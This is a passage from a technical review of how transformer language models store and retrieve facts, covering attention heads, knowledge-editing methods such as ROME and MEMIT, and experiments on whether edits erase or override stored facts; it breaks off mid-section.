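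They then checked the scores against the heads' behavior. In Llama-3.1 8B, a head's score for country-to-capital correlated at 0.85 with how often the head promoted the capital when the model read a country's name, but the correlation was 0.46 for matching products to companies. Zeroing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores cut accuracy on capital questions from 97% to 0%, while zeroing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed about the same, at 89% before and 90% after.

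This is stronger evidence than the match rates, because the weights alone predicted which heads the model would need. However, the test used only pairs of single-token words, which favors common names, so it provides little evidence about the obscure people and products that make up much of CounterFact.

A single head can have a large influence. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told Pythia-1.4b a false capital, for example that Poland's is London, and then asked for the capital. Across about 63,000 such prompts, the model gave the true capital 43% of the time. When they multiplied the value vector of one head in layer 15 by −0.7, this fell to 4%, and the false capital's share rose from 26% to 86%. A negative multiplier makes the head suppress the words it used to promote, which goes further than switching it off. Strengthening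 the head raised the share of true capitals only to 50%.

Decomposing that head's output-value matrix gave many geographical words, and the head's effect did not carry over to CounterFact's wider range of subjects. Yu and colleagues also found a second head with similar effects on capitals but much less readable weights. A head can therefore matter for a fact even if the fact can't be read from its weights, so the match rates could also miss some associations.

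### Storing facts without an MLP

Attention can certainly store facts if a model has nothing else. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, studied one-layer models that contain attention but no MLPs, and gave an example small enough to check by hand. Astrid and Bernard were born in Singapore and Colin in Malaysia. Astrid and Colin live in Malaysia and Bernard in Singapore. One head can store all six facts in these weights:

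| Token attended to | Score for Malaysia | Score for Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head attends equally to the person and the relation, so it averages their two rows. "Astrid lives in" gives 1 for Malaysia and 0 for Singapore. "Bernard lives in" gives 1 for Malaysia and 2 for Singapore, because Bernard's row outweighs the relation's. The head also gives the correct answer for the other four facts.

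Astrid's row in this table is empty, and the answer that she lives in Malaysia comes from the default in the "lives in" row, so no single entry holds that fact. An editor could change the answer to Singapore by giving her the same row as Bernard. Changing the "lives in" row instead would also change the answer for everyone else whose row is empty.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction that also needs no MLP. It uses one attention head for each relation, and the heads perform the nonlinear step of selecting the answer that fits the question. Both results show what attention can do, but a trained language model also has large MLPs and may never use its heads this way.

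### How several heads add up to one answer

Trained models show a similar kind of addition. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Because every component adds to the residual stream, a word's final score, or logit, is approximately the sum of each component's contribution. The researchers also split each attention head's contribution into the part that came from the subject's tokens and the part that came from the relation's tokens.

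They sorted heads by the ratio of these two parts, averaged over prompts with the same relation:

- A **subject head** gets more than ten times as much of its support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. It promotes attributes of the subject even when they do not fit the question. For example, one such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for his country.
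- A **relation head** has the opposite ratio. It promotes many words of the right kind, such as countries, with little regard to the subject.
- A **mixed head** falls between these limits and takes substantial support from both.

MLPs at the final token also promoted words of the right kind without favoring the correct one. If components that worked against the answer are excluded, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct word's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary.

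Invented numbers show how this can work when no head gives the right answer alone. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and ignore the MLPs:

| Contribution | Paris | France | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mixed head | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The subject and mixed heads give France their highest score, and the relation head gives New York its highest, but Paris has the highest total. If an editor rewrites only the subject head, so that it gives 1.5 to New York and nothing to Paris or France, New York rises to 3.0 and Paris falls to 3.2, so the model still answers Paris. Giving New York 2.0 instead would change the answer, with a lead of only 0.3. But a subject head also responds to other questions about the tower, so the stronger edit might put New York into answers about its color or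 architect.

Editing only the relation head would be worse, because the edit would have to add more than 2.7 to New York's score and would add about as much for the Louvre or any other landmark.

A real head in Pythia-2.8b, head 22 in layer 23, shows the same addition on a smaller scale. On a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the subject's tokens contributed 1.23 to "French" and 1.18 to "France" through this head. The relation's tokens contributed 0.31 to "French" and 0.42 to "France", so "France" had the higher total, 1.59 to 1.53.

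Chughtai and colleagues tested how much each group of components matters by removing only its direct contribution to the logits, because other components often compensate when one is removed entirely. On questions about countries, the model's loss rose by 250% when they removed the contribution of subject heads, 710% for relation heads, 375% for mixed heads and 207% for MLPs. On questions about sports, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss by only 17%.

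This gives editing at the storage site one advantage. Subject heads and mixed heads both read the vector at the subject, so changing that vector can redirect all of them at once, whereas editing attention weights may require changes to several heads. However, the head types may be less distinct in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favored the right answer for the subject because earlier attention had copied information about the subject onto the relation's tokens.

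### Early attention in Qwen models

The main evidence for early subject attention comes from the cross-architecture study by Choe and colleagues. They studied 17 models: five from the GPT family, three LLaMA models, five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and four models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and LLaMA models on the output of its R1 reasoning model. For each model, they used 100 facts that it recalled correctly.

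Their first two tests gave conflicting results. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention had a large effect that was concentrated in very few layers. But severing such a layer, by holding it at its corrupted value, removed little of the recovery. The table gives the share of the recovery that disappeared when they severed the layer with the most concentrated effect.

| Model | Attention layer severed | MLP layer severed |
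|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention matters less in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, the opposite of what restoration suggested. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing a single layer does not suppress attention properly.

They replaced it with a knockout that sets all attention outputs, or all MLP outputs, at the last subject token to zero for five consecutive layers. Like Geva and colleagues, they then counted subject-related words among the model's top 50, but they also accepted words of similar meaning, as measured by a separate language model. In the Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention now caused a substantial drop. They show these drops as curves and give exact effect sizes only for severing.

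The knockout is a stronger intervention, but its result does not simply correct the earlier one, because the two tests measure different things. Severing one layer tests whether the model can still recover the right answer, while zeroing five layers tests whether words related to the subject still rank near the top, and many of those words have nothing to do with the question.

If early attention only assembled names from several tokens, it should matter much less for subjects that are one token long. As a control, Choe and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with such subjects and repeated the restoration test. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek derivative still relied on early attention more than the GPT-type models did, which suggests that early attention does more than assemble names. A token can also attend to itself, and the output-value matrix then acts on that token's own vector, much as an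 MLP would. This could be a lookup of facts, or a step that the MLPs need before their own lookup.

The study did not explain why Qwen differs. MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not separate the two groups. The DeepSeek models mostly behaved like the models they came from, which suggests that the pattern was present before DeepSeek's training. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, gave inconsistent results.

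### Whether relations and entities have separate stores

Another argument that attention modules hold facts starts from the relation instead of the subject. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reworked the 21,919 CounterFact edits so that the model must name the relation. With the usual prompt, the model names the twin city of Lyon, and the edit changes its answer from Beirut to Manila. The new prompt is "The relation between Lyon and Manila is", and the edited model should answer "twin city". Wei, Yu and colleagues reasoned that if a model stored each fact as a unit, editing the answer to one prompt should also change the answer to the other.

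Editing the relation did not reliably change the object. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model named the relation it was trained to give almost every time, but it preferred the new object in only 28% of cases. Changing the object gave a relation score of 96%, but this is weak evidence that edits transfer in that direction, because a different editing method that changed the object only 30% of the time still scored 83%. After the ROME edits, the new object led the old one by an average of 98 percentage points, while the corresponding lead for the relation was 0.17.

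They also ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. Middle-layer attention at the last corrupted token had a pronounced effect, and the severing experiments implicated attention layers 10 to 20. In a follow-up, *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that models store entity and relation knowledge separately, and that attention holds a significant part of the relation knowledge.

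The editing results can be explained without separate stores. Even if one component held the whole fact, an edit that makes the model output "twin city" need not also make it output "Manila". ROME fails to reverse facts for much the same reason. Wei and colleagues attribute the weakness of relation edits to methods that leave attention unchanged. But they did not try editing attention, and ROME changed the answers to their relation prompts by editing only an MLP.

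The tracing results could also reflect attention moving information rather than storing it. Corrupting the words "twin city of" obscures the relation in the question, and attention has to combine those words and carry that information to the final token. Restoring attention there would therefore help even if it stored nothing. The relation heads in Pythia are somewhat better evidence that attention contributes knowledge about relations, since they supply lists of suitable answers. However, that knowledge is about which words are cities, not which city is Lyon's twin.

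### Storing a fact or decoding it

The main objection to this view is that a head that turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris" may only be decoding information that an MLP added. The vector at "Tower" already contains information about the tower's location by the time an extraction head acts. A head that translates any landmark's location into a city name would produce "Paris" without holding any fact about the tower.

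Some evidence from Pythia fits this reading. Chughtai and colleagues applied the output-value matrices of subject heads directly to the enriched vectors of various subjects. One head they had identified from sports questions gave "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. It seems to read out whatever the vector contains within a broad category. But another head, which usually outputs country names, gave "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, so a head may also respond to the name itself.

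Reading weights through word embeddings only partly avoids the objection. No MLP has processed the embeddings, but the score $G_{s,t}$ depends on them as well as on the head, and they contain some associations of their own. Geva and colleagues found that, for the best of a subject's token embeddings, about 19% of the top 50 words in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J were related to the subject. If the embedding of "France" already resembles that of "Paris", a head that only passes on geographical information will appear to store the pair.

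To test whether a head stores a fact or decodes it from the vector at "Tower", an experiment could change only the location encoded in that vector, from Paris to New York, and keep everything that identifies the tower. A head that stores the fact would still promote Paris, because it responds to the tower's identity, while a head that decodes the location would promote New York. Rewriting the head's weights would not distinguish the two, because the answer should change in either case.

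None of these studies ran that experiment. ROME comes close, because it changes the subject's vector and the unchanged heads then output the new object. But its search does not have to preserve the tower's identity, and the new information may outweigh a stored association.

In the closest test, Geva and colleagues gave the attention modules of GPT-2 XL subject vectors from earlier layers, before most of the enrichment, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Much of the extraction therefore depends on enrichment, as the decoding account predicts. The rest could come from facts in the heads or from other tokens, which kept their normal vectors and may already have received information about the subject. Geva and colleagues did not check separately whether the heads with a matching pair in their weights still produced the answer from the early vectors, which would have been the most direct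 test of their own claim.

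## The view that edits override retrieval and leave the stored fact in place

A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York may still hold the information that it is in Paris. Suppose five middle-layer MLPs each add one unit of "Paris" to the vector at "Tower", and ROME rewrites one of them so that it adds ten units of "New York" instead. The vector now contains ten units of "New York" and four of "Paris", which the other four layers still supply. The extraction heads deliver the stronger signal, so the model answers "New York".

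Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) defend a strong form of this view in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They argue that ROME and MEMIT write an amplified signal at the subject, that later attention layers respond disproportionately to it, and that the original fact stays encoded but no longer reaches the answer. They start from the observation that when experimenters disable one layer of a model, later layers often compensate, which suggests that the model can recall a fact by several routes. If so, changing a single matrix should rarely change the answer unless the change overrides the other routes.

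The view claims both that attention retrieves the new object rather than the original and that the original is still stored. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other. In the example above, the edit overrides retrieval in the network as a whole, but it also overwrites the one unit of Paris that the edited layer used to supply.

### Knowledge circuits after ROME and after fine-tuning

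Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, compared the components that produce an answer before and after an edit. They treated the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. To find the knowledge circuit for a fact, they removed one edge $e$ at a time, by setting what it carries to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the object $o$ fell:

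$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

They discarded edges that scored below a threshold of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, they would discard an edge if removing it cut the probability of "Paris" from 40% to 39.8% (a score of 0.005), but keep it if removing it cut the probability to 36% (a score of 0.105). In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than a tenth of the full graph kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to find them. An answer counted as right if it ranked in the top ten.

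The main editing example is the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by", with "Intel" as the new object. Before the edit, an extraction head in layer 15 attended to "Controller" and passed on that word. After a ROME edit to an MLP, the head passed on "Intel", although its weights had not changed. In further tests on layers 6, 12 and 18, the new object reached its highest probability a few layers above the edited layer.

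Fine-tuning a single MLP layer on the new answer promoted that answer more directly. "Intel" jumped to the top of the ranking at the edited layer, and when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned layer 0, that layer's MLP alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10. An MLP that promotes the new object this directly probably doesn't need an extraction head, because it can write the object at the final token. The override account emphasizes attention, so it fits ROME better than this kind of fine-tuning.

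Both edits also made the model answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. In another example, Yao and colleagues changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. Before the edit, the model correctly named the capital and the currency of his home country. Afterward, it answered "China" to both questions. An extraction head that had extracted the answer to the whole question now extracted the edited object.

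Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may "merely add signals" to a circuit without altering what the model stores. Their examples show a new signal reaching existing heads but give weaker evidence about storage. The unedited model gave "Intel" a probability near zero, so that edit supplied a missing answer rather than replacing a correct one, and they could not test whether an original answer survived. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, report that circuits in GPT-2 that hold more knowledge resist fine-tuning more than the remaining weights do, but they found the same resistance in a circuit extracted from a grammar task.

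### Features that appear and disappear in Gemma-2-2B

Friedman and Song (2026) made the same kind of comparison at a finer scale in *Circuit-Diff*. They used MEMIT to edit layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, with one fact per edited model, and described the model's activity with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that stands in for the MLPs and breaks their computation into about 426,000 features. Only a few features are active on any one prompt, and researchers interpret each feature from the texts that activate it most. For each prompt, the transcoder yields an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer.

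Friedman and Song built one graph before the edit and one after it, using the same transcoder for both. They scored every feature at every token by how its activation $a$ changed:

$$\delta = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{\max(a_{\text{after}},\, a_{\text{before}})}$$

A feature that goes from 0 to 3 scores 1 and counts as having appeared. One that goes from 3 to 0 scores −1 and counts as having disappeared. One that falls from 4 to 3 scores −0.25.

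This comparison alone flags far too much. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the edited graph counted as having appeared. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much the same edit shifted features on neighborhood prompts, where the answer should stay the same, and kept only changes larger than 99% of those shifts. With this filter, 14.0% of the edited graph counted as gained and 3.2% of the original graph as lost.

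One of the edits moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The features that disappeared were mostly at the final token in layers 15 to 25, with some at the words "in the". The leading ones respond to texts about the Grand Palais and the Louvre. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited, and at the final token in late layers. Some of the new features concern topics associated with Rome, such as Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy, rather than the city's name.

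This seems to fit the override account, since the new object enters at the subject and the old one vanishes where the model reads out its answer. But the lack of large losses at the subject does not show that the edited layers kept the old fact. A transcoder feature responds to the input of an MLP, and MEMIT changes the matrix that produces the output, so features related to Paris could keep firing at "Tower" even if the edited matrices no longer wrote anything about Paris.

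To test whether the flagged features matter, Friedman and Song changed groups of them in the unedited model, on 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new object's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equally large set chosen only for its influence on the answer. The method was less effective at finding features that carried the original object, where it had no clear advantage over the comparison set. Suppressing the features that had disappeared lowered the original object's logit by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for the comparison set, but after filtering, the comparison set lowered it more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8.

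The transcoder also describes the edited model less well than the original. A score that measures how much of the computation its features account for fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on neighborhood prompts. These features may be unable to represent part of what an edit does.

Edits may have something in common, however. A layer 7 feature with no clear meaning ranked among the most changed in 12 of 25 edits to unrelated facts. In the Eiffel Tower example, it was active at the subject. Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing itself rather than the content of any fact.

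### How much each component contributes after an edit

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured which components favor the new object once an edit is in place. They compared four methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and in-context editing, which changes no weights and instead states the new fact in the prompt, along with some examples. For an attention or MLP module with output $c$, the contribution to a word $y$ is

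$$C(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid h + c)}{P(y \mid h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the final token just before the module adds $c$, and the logit lens supplies both probabilities. The contribution difference is the change that the edit causes:

$$\Delta C(y) = C_{\text{edited}}(y) - C_{\text{unedited}}(y)$$

If an attention module raised the log-probability of "New York" by 0.2 before the edit and by 1.7 after it, its contribution difference for "New York" is 1.5.

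Cao and colleagues examined about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method, all to facts the unedited model had answered correctly. In successful edits, attention in the middle-to-late layers supplied most of the gain for the new object. MLPs added very little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA-2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs together suppressed the original object. The pattern was similar for all four methods, and it led Cao and colleagues to design MEGA, which steers attention activations instead of changing weights.

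Attention's large share is expected from the architecture. ROME and MEMIT write the new object at the last subject token, Cao and colleagues measure contributions at the final token, and only attention moves information between the two. So attention would promote the new object at the final token whether or not the edit had erased the original.

The suppression result is ambiguous for a different reason. Probabilities must add up to one, so a module that raises the logit of "New York" also lowers the log-probability of "Paris". In a vocabulary of just these two words, with logits of 2 for Paris and 0 for New York, Paris has a probability of 88%. If a module then adds 4 to New York's logit and nothing to Paris's, the probability of Paris falls to 12%. The module's contribution to the log-probability of Paris is −2.0, even though it left the Paris logit unchanged. A negative contribution can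 therefore mean that a component lowers the original object's logit, has stopped raising it, or only raises a competitor's. Comparing raw logits would help to separate these cases.

In-context editing is the most informative of the four methods here. It changes the model's answer without changing any weights, so the original fact must still be in the model. This shows that information arriving through attention can override a stored fact. It also means that the attribution pattern cannot test for erasure, since it appears when erasure is impossible and would probably appear after a real erasure too.

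### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov and colleagues tested the storage claim more directly by disabling edits and checking whether the original answer came back. They also tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights by training a single mask $K$, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry deletes the weights where the mask is zero and keeps the rest.

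Each ROME edit produces its own version of $\hat W$. During training, Holmov and colleagues inserted the matrix that belonged to each fact, applied the shared mask, and updated only the mask. They minimized the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max\!\left(0,\; 3 - \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o^*)}\right),$$

where $o$ is the original object and $o^*$ the new one. The first term, weighted by $\beta = 3.26$, penalizes differences between the masked model's predictions and those of the unedited model. The second penalizes the mask if the share $s$ of deleted weights exceeds 10%. The third reaches zero only when the original object is at least $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the new one. The mask took values between 0 and 1 during training, so that gradient descent could adjust it, and Holmov and colleagues converted these to zeros and ones afterwards.

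They trained the ROME masks on 3,000 CounterFact edits from ten relations and tested them on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. The models were GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. For MEMIT, they applied 1,000 edits as one batch, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on a separate batch of 1,000. An edit counts as reversed if the original object becomes more probable than the new one.

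| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Reversed, training edits | Reversed, test edits | Top word matches the unedited model, test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
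| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the original object was ahead in at most 7.2% of cases, and in only 0.2% for ROME on GPT-2 XL. On ten relations absent from training, the ROME masks still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2, so they probably did not just learn which answers are common for the training relations.

The masks also did not work by breaking the model. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, was 17.8 for unedited GPT-2 XL, rose to 44.5 after ROME, and fell to 25.7 with the mask. ROME had done little damage to LLaMA-3.2, and the mask slightly raised that model's perplexity, from 9.6 to 10.1.

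Holmov and colleagues then kept the mask active while ROME was making new edits. The success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, and the drop was consistent across relations. They conclude that edits need the weights that the mask removes. "Need" is too strong, because more than a third of the edits still succeeded. They also compared the result with ordinary ROME, not with a random mask of the same size, so part of the drop could come from disabling some of the matrix that ROME writes to, regardless of which weights are disabled.

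The reversal rate is also a lenient measure, because a reversal means only that the model again gives Paris a higher probability than New York, even if both are improbable. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of only 4.5%, so many of the "original facts" were probably not answers the model would have given. Matching the unedited model's top word is a stricter test of restored behavior, but that word may itself be wrong. For LLaMA-3.2, the average probability was about 0.002% for the original objects and 0.02% for the new ones after editing. ROME normally makes the new object very probable, so these values may reflect a problem with how the objects were split into tokens.

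### A larger contribution does not require more attention

Holmov and colleagues attribute their results to "overattention". They used the logit lens to split the residual stream into contributions from attention and MLP layers to an object's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55 to the new object, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13, and attention contributions rose sharply in the layers above. LLaMA-3.2 showed only a modest change at the edited layer, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. MLPs above the edited layer behaved broadly the same for original and new objects, apart from a late rise in LLaMA-3.2. The masks removed the jumps in attention contributions in both models. Holmov and colleagues infer that overattention causes edits to succeed and is not merely a side effect.

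These measurements are of attention's output, though, not its weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a head's output also depends on the vectors it reads, so the weights alone don't determine it.

Suppose a head at the final token gives "Tower" a weight of 0.3, and the vector it reads there has a value of 1 in the direction of the answer. The head's contribution is their product, 0.3. If an edit raises that value to 5, the contribution becomes 1.5, although the head attends to "Tower" as much as before. A change in attention alone could not raise the contribution above 1, because the weight cannot exceed 1.

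Kobayashi and colleagues found that separator tokens in BERT, an older language model, received very large attention weights but contributed little to the output, because the vectors that the heads copied from them were small.

An edit could also weaken the original fact without erasing it or changing any attention weights. Attention modules rescale their input to a roughly fixed length before they use it. If the vector at "Tower" has a component of 3 for Paris and 4 for everything else, its length is 5, and scaling it to length 1 makes the Paris component 0.6. An edit that adds 12 in a new direction increases the length to 13, which reduces the scaled Paris component to 0.23. The information about Paris is still in the residual stream, but every head that reads the vector receives a Paris component less than half as large as before.

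Wang and colleagues measured attention weights directly and found that attention drifts towards the edited subject. It is still unclear whether edits depend on that drift. The masks can't settle this, because they act on the MLP. If a mask removes the strong signal at the subject, attention contributions will fall whether the signal had increased the attention weights on the subject or had only given the heads a larger vector to copy.

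### Whether the edited matrix kept the original fact

When a mask brings back the original answer, some part of the network must still be able to supply it. That part doesn't have to be the edited matrix, because ROME changes only one layer and leaves everything stored in the others intact.

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of ROME makes this concrete. The unedited matrix mapped the key $(1,0)$ to itself, and the edited matrix maps it to $(0,2)$. Now let a mask delete the one entry that produces the new value:

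$$\hat W \odot K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The masked matrix maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$, so the layer now writes neither the new value nor the old one for this key. If the model answers "Paris" again, the answer must come from other layers. In the example with five MLPs, the mask would remove the ten units of New York and leave the four units of Paris from the unedited layers.

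Holmov and colleagues' own pruning tests suggest that something like this happens in real models. They set the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero instead of training a mask. Deleting about 40% of the matrix's weights in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in LLaMA-3.2, brought the reversal rate to roughly 90%. Zeroing these weights worked far better than restoring their pre-edit values. Deleting so many of a matrix's largest weights should damage much of what it stores, including any original fact. The model still went back to preferring the original object, which suggests that other layers supplied it. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the outputs of several middle layers add up.

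The trained masks also probably do not work by removing the edit. Holmov and colleagues report a mean update size of 1.85 at the positions that the GPT-2 XL mask deletes, compared with 18.47 over all edited positions. Only 18% of the deleted weights coincided with large ROME updates. Where the update is small, deleting a weight mostly removes its original value. The mask may therefore be closer to a second edit that counteracts the first. The MEMIT results support this interpretation, since a mask on one layer reversed most edits even though MEMIT's changes to the other layers stayed in place.

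A different method of reversal comes closer to taking out the edit itself. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME's update is also a rank-one matrix, and often a large one, so it should be among the top pieces. Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 of these, without training or knowing which fact had changed. In GPT-2 XL, the top piece closely matched the update (cosine similarity 0.98). Removing it alone restored the unedited model's next word for 87% of 310 edits, and removing 11 pieces restored about 94%. The best results were 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. At Qwen's best setting, 26% of the edits were still in force, and for the other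 11% the model gave neither the new object nor its original output.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the top piece nearly subtracts the update, which returns the matrix close to its original state. The old association remained recoverable from the weights because ROME adds its update to the old matrix instead of replacing the matrix. But when the model runs, ROME's constraint makes the edited matrix return the new value $v_*$ for the edited key, so the old value remains in that output only to the extent that $v_*$ includes it.

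Whether an edit leaves the stored fact in place thus depends on what "stored" means. The network as a whole often keeps the original fact, and edited models that revert to the original object when the context changes are further evidence of this. A suitable operation can also recover the fact from the edited matrix. But the strongest form of the override view requires the edited matrix to still contribute "Paris" at the subject, and neither finding shows that it does.

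Holmov and colleagues also use suppression to explain why edits fail to spread to related facts. If other layers still supply Paris, a question that doesn't activate the edited key could use the old information. But an edit that completely overwrote one association could also fail to spread, because related facts have their own keys and values.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

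To settle the dispute over attention, an experimenter could vary attention weights and vectors independently. One test would run the edited model but force every head at the final token to use its attention weights from before the edit. If the model still answers "New York", the edit works through what the heads read at the subject and doesn't need extra attention. If the answer returns to "Paris", the edit depends on the change in attention. The reverse test would use the edited model's attention weights with the unedited model's vectors, to see whether the shift in attention alone is enough to suppress "Paris".

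Circuit-Diff cannot currently provide this evidence, because attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed when tracing how one feature affects another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by the interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs. Comparing such graphs before and after an edit could show whether the new features at "Tower" cause a head to attend there more.

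The test for storage still needs a control that removes the layer's contribution from the unedited model. An experimenter could zero that MLP's output at the last subject token and sort the facts by whether the model still answers correctly. If it answers a fact correctly, the layer was not necessary for that fact, so reversing an edit there does not show what the layer's matrix kept. If a mask on the edited matrix restores "Paris" for a fact that the model lost in the control, other layers cannot be the source, and the matrix must still supply something the answer depends on. The pruning results suggest that few facts may depend on any single layer. If so, the test would have to cover all the middle layers at once.

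## The view that a successful edit says little about where a fact is held

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence of where a fact was held. They first locate a component that seems responsible for the fact, such as a middle-layer MLP for the Eiffel Tower's location. If editing that component makes the model answer "New York", they conclude that it held the fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reasons this way when it counts the success of editing methods as evidence that MLPs store knowledge, as does *MLPs are Hebbians*.

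To conclude that a fact is held where an edit succeeded, one must also assume that the edit would have failed, or worked less well, at a component that did not hold the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out that a successful edit at the suggested location cannot show this on its own, because the same change might be possible elsewhere. Meng and colleagues compared layers when they developed ROME, but only using results averaged over many facts.

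### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues separately traced 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many facts, the strongest effect was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If an edit works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best at the layers where tracing found the strongest effect for that fact.

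They edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "New York" from 1% to 80% scores 0.79/0.99, or about 0.80. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between edit scores and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

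They then fitted regressions to predict the score of fact $i$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{score}_{i\ell} = \beta_\ell + \gamma_\ell\, T_{i\ell}$$

Here $\beta_\ell$ is a baseline for the layer and $T_{i\ell}$ is the tracing effect for that fact at that layer. With the baseline alone, the regression accounted for 94.7% of the variance in scores. Adding the tracing term raised this to 94.8%.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for the tracing effect to explain. Scores on paraphrases give a fairer test because they vary for many other reasons. The layer accounted for 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

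A fact spread thinly over all the layers would also produce this result, since every edit would then change part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues checked 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added just 0.2 points. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs.

The missing correlation could mean that edit success does not depend on where the fact is stored, or that tracing does not find where it is stored. The second possibility remains open because tracing and zeroing both act on activations, while an edit changes weights. In either case, the argument that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored loses a premise.

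### Five versions of the editing problem

Tracing restores a true answer after noise obscures the subject, whereas a normal edit makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch hid a relationship between tracing effects and edit success, so they tested four other editing problems that more closely resemble tracing. They edited with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one or five MLP layers. The last column shows the largest gain in explained variance that adding the tracing effect produced for any of these four methods.

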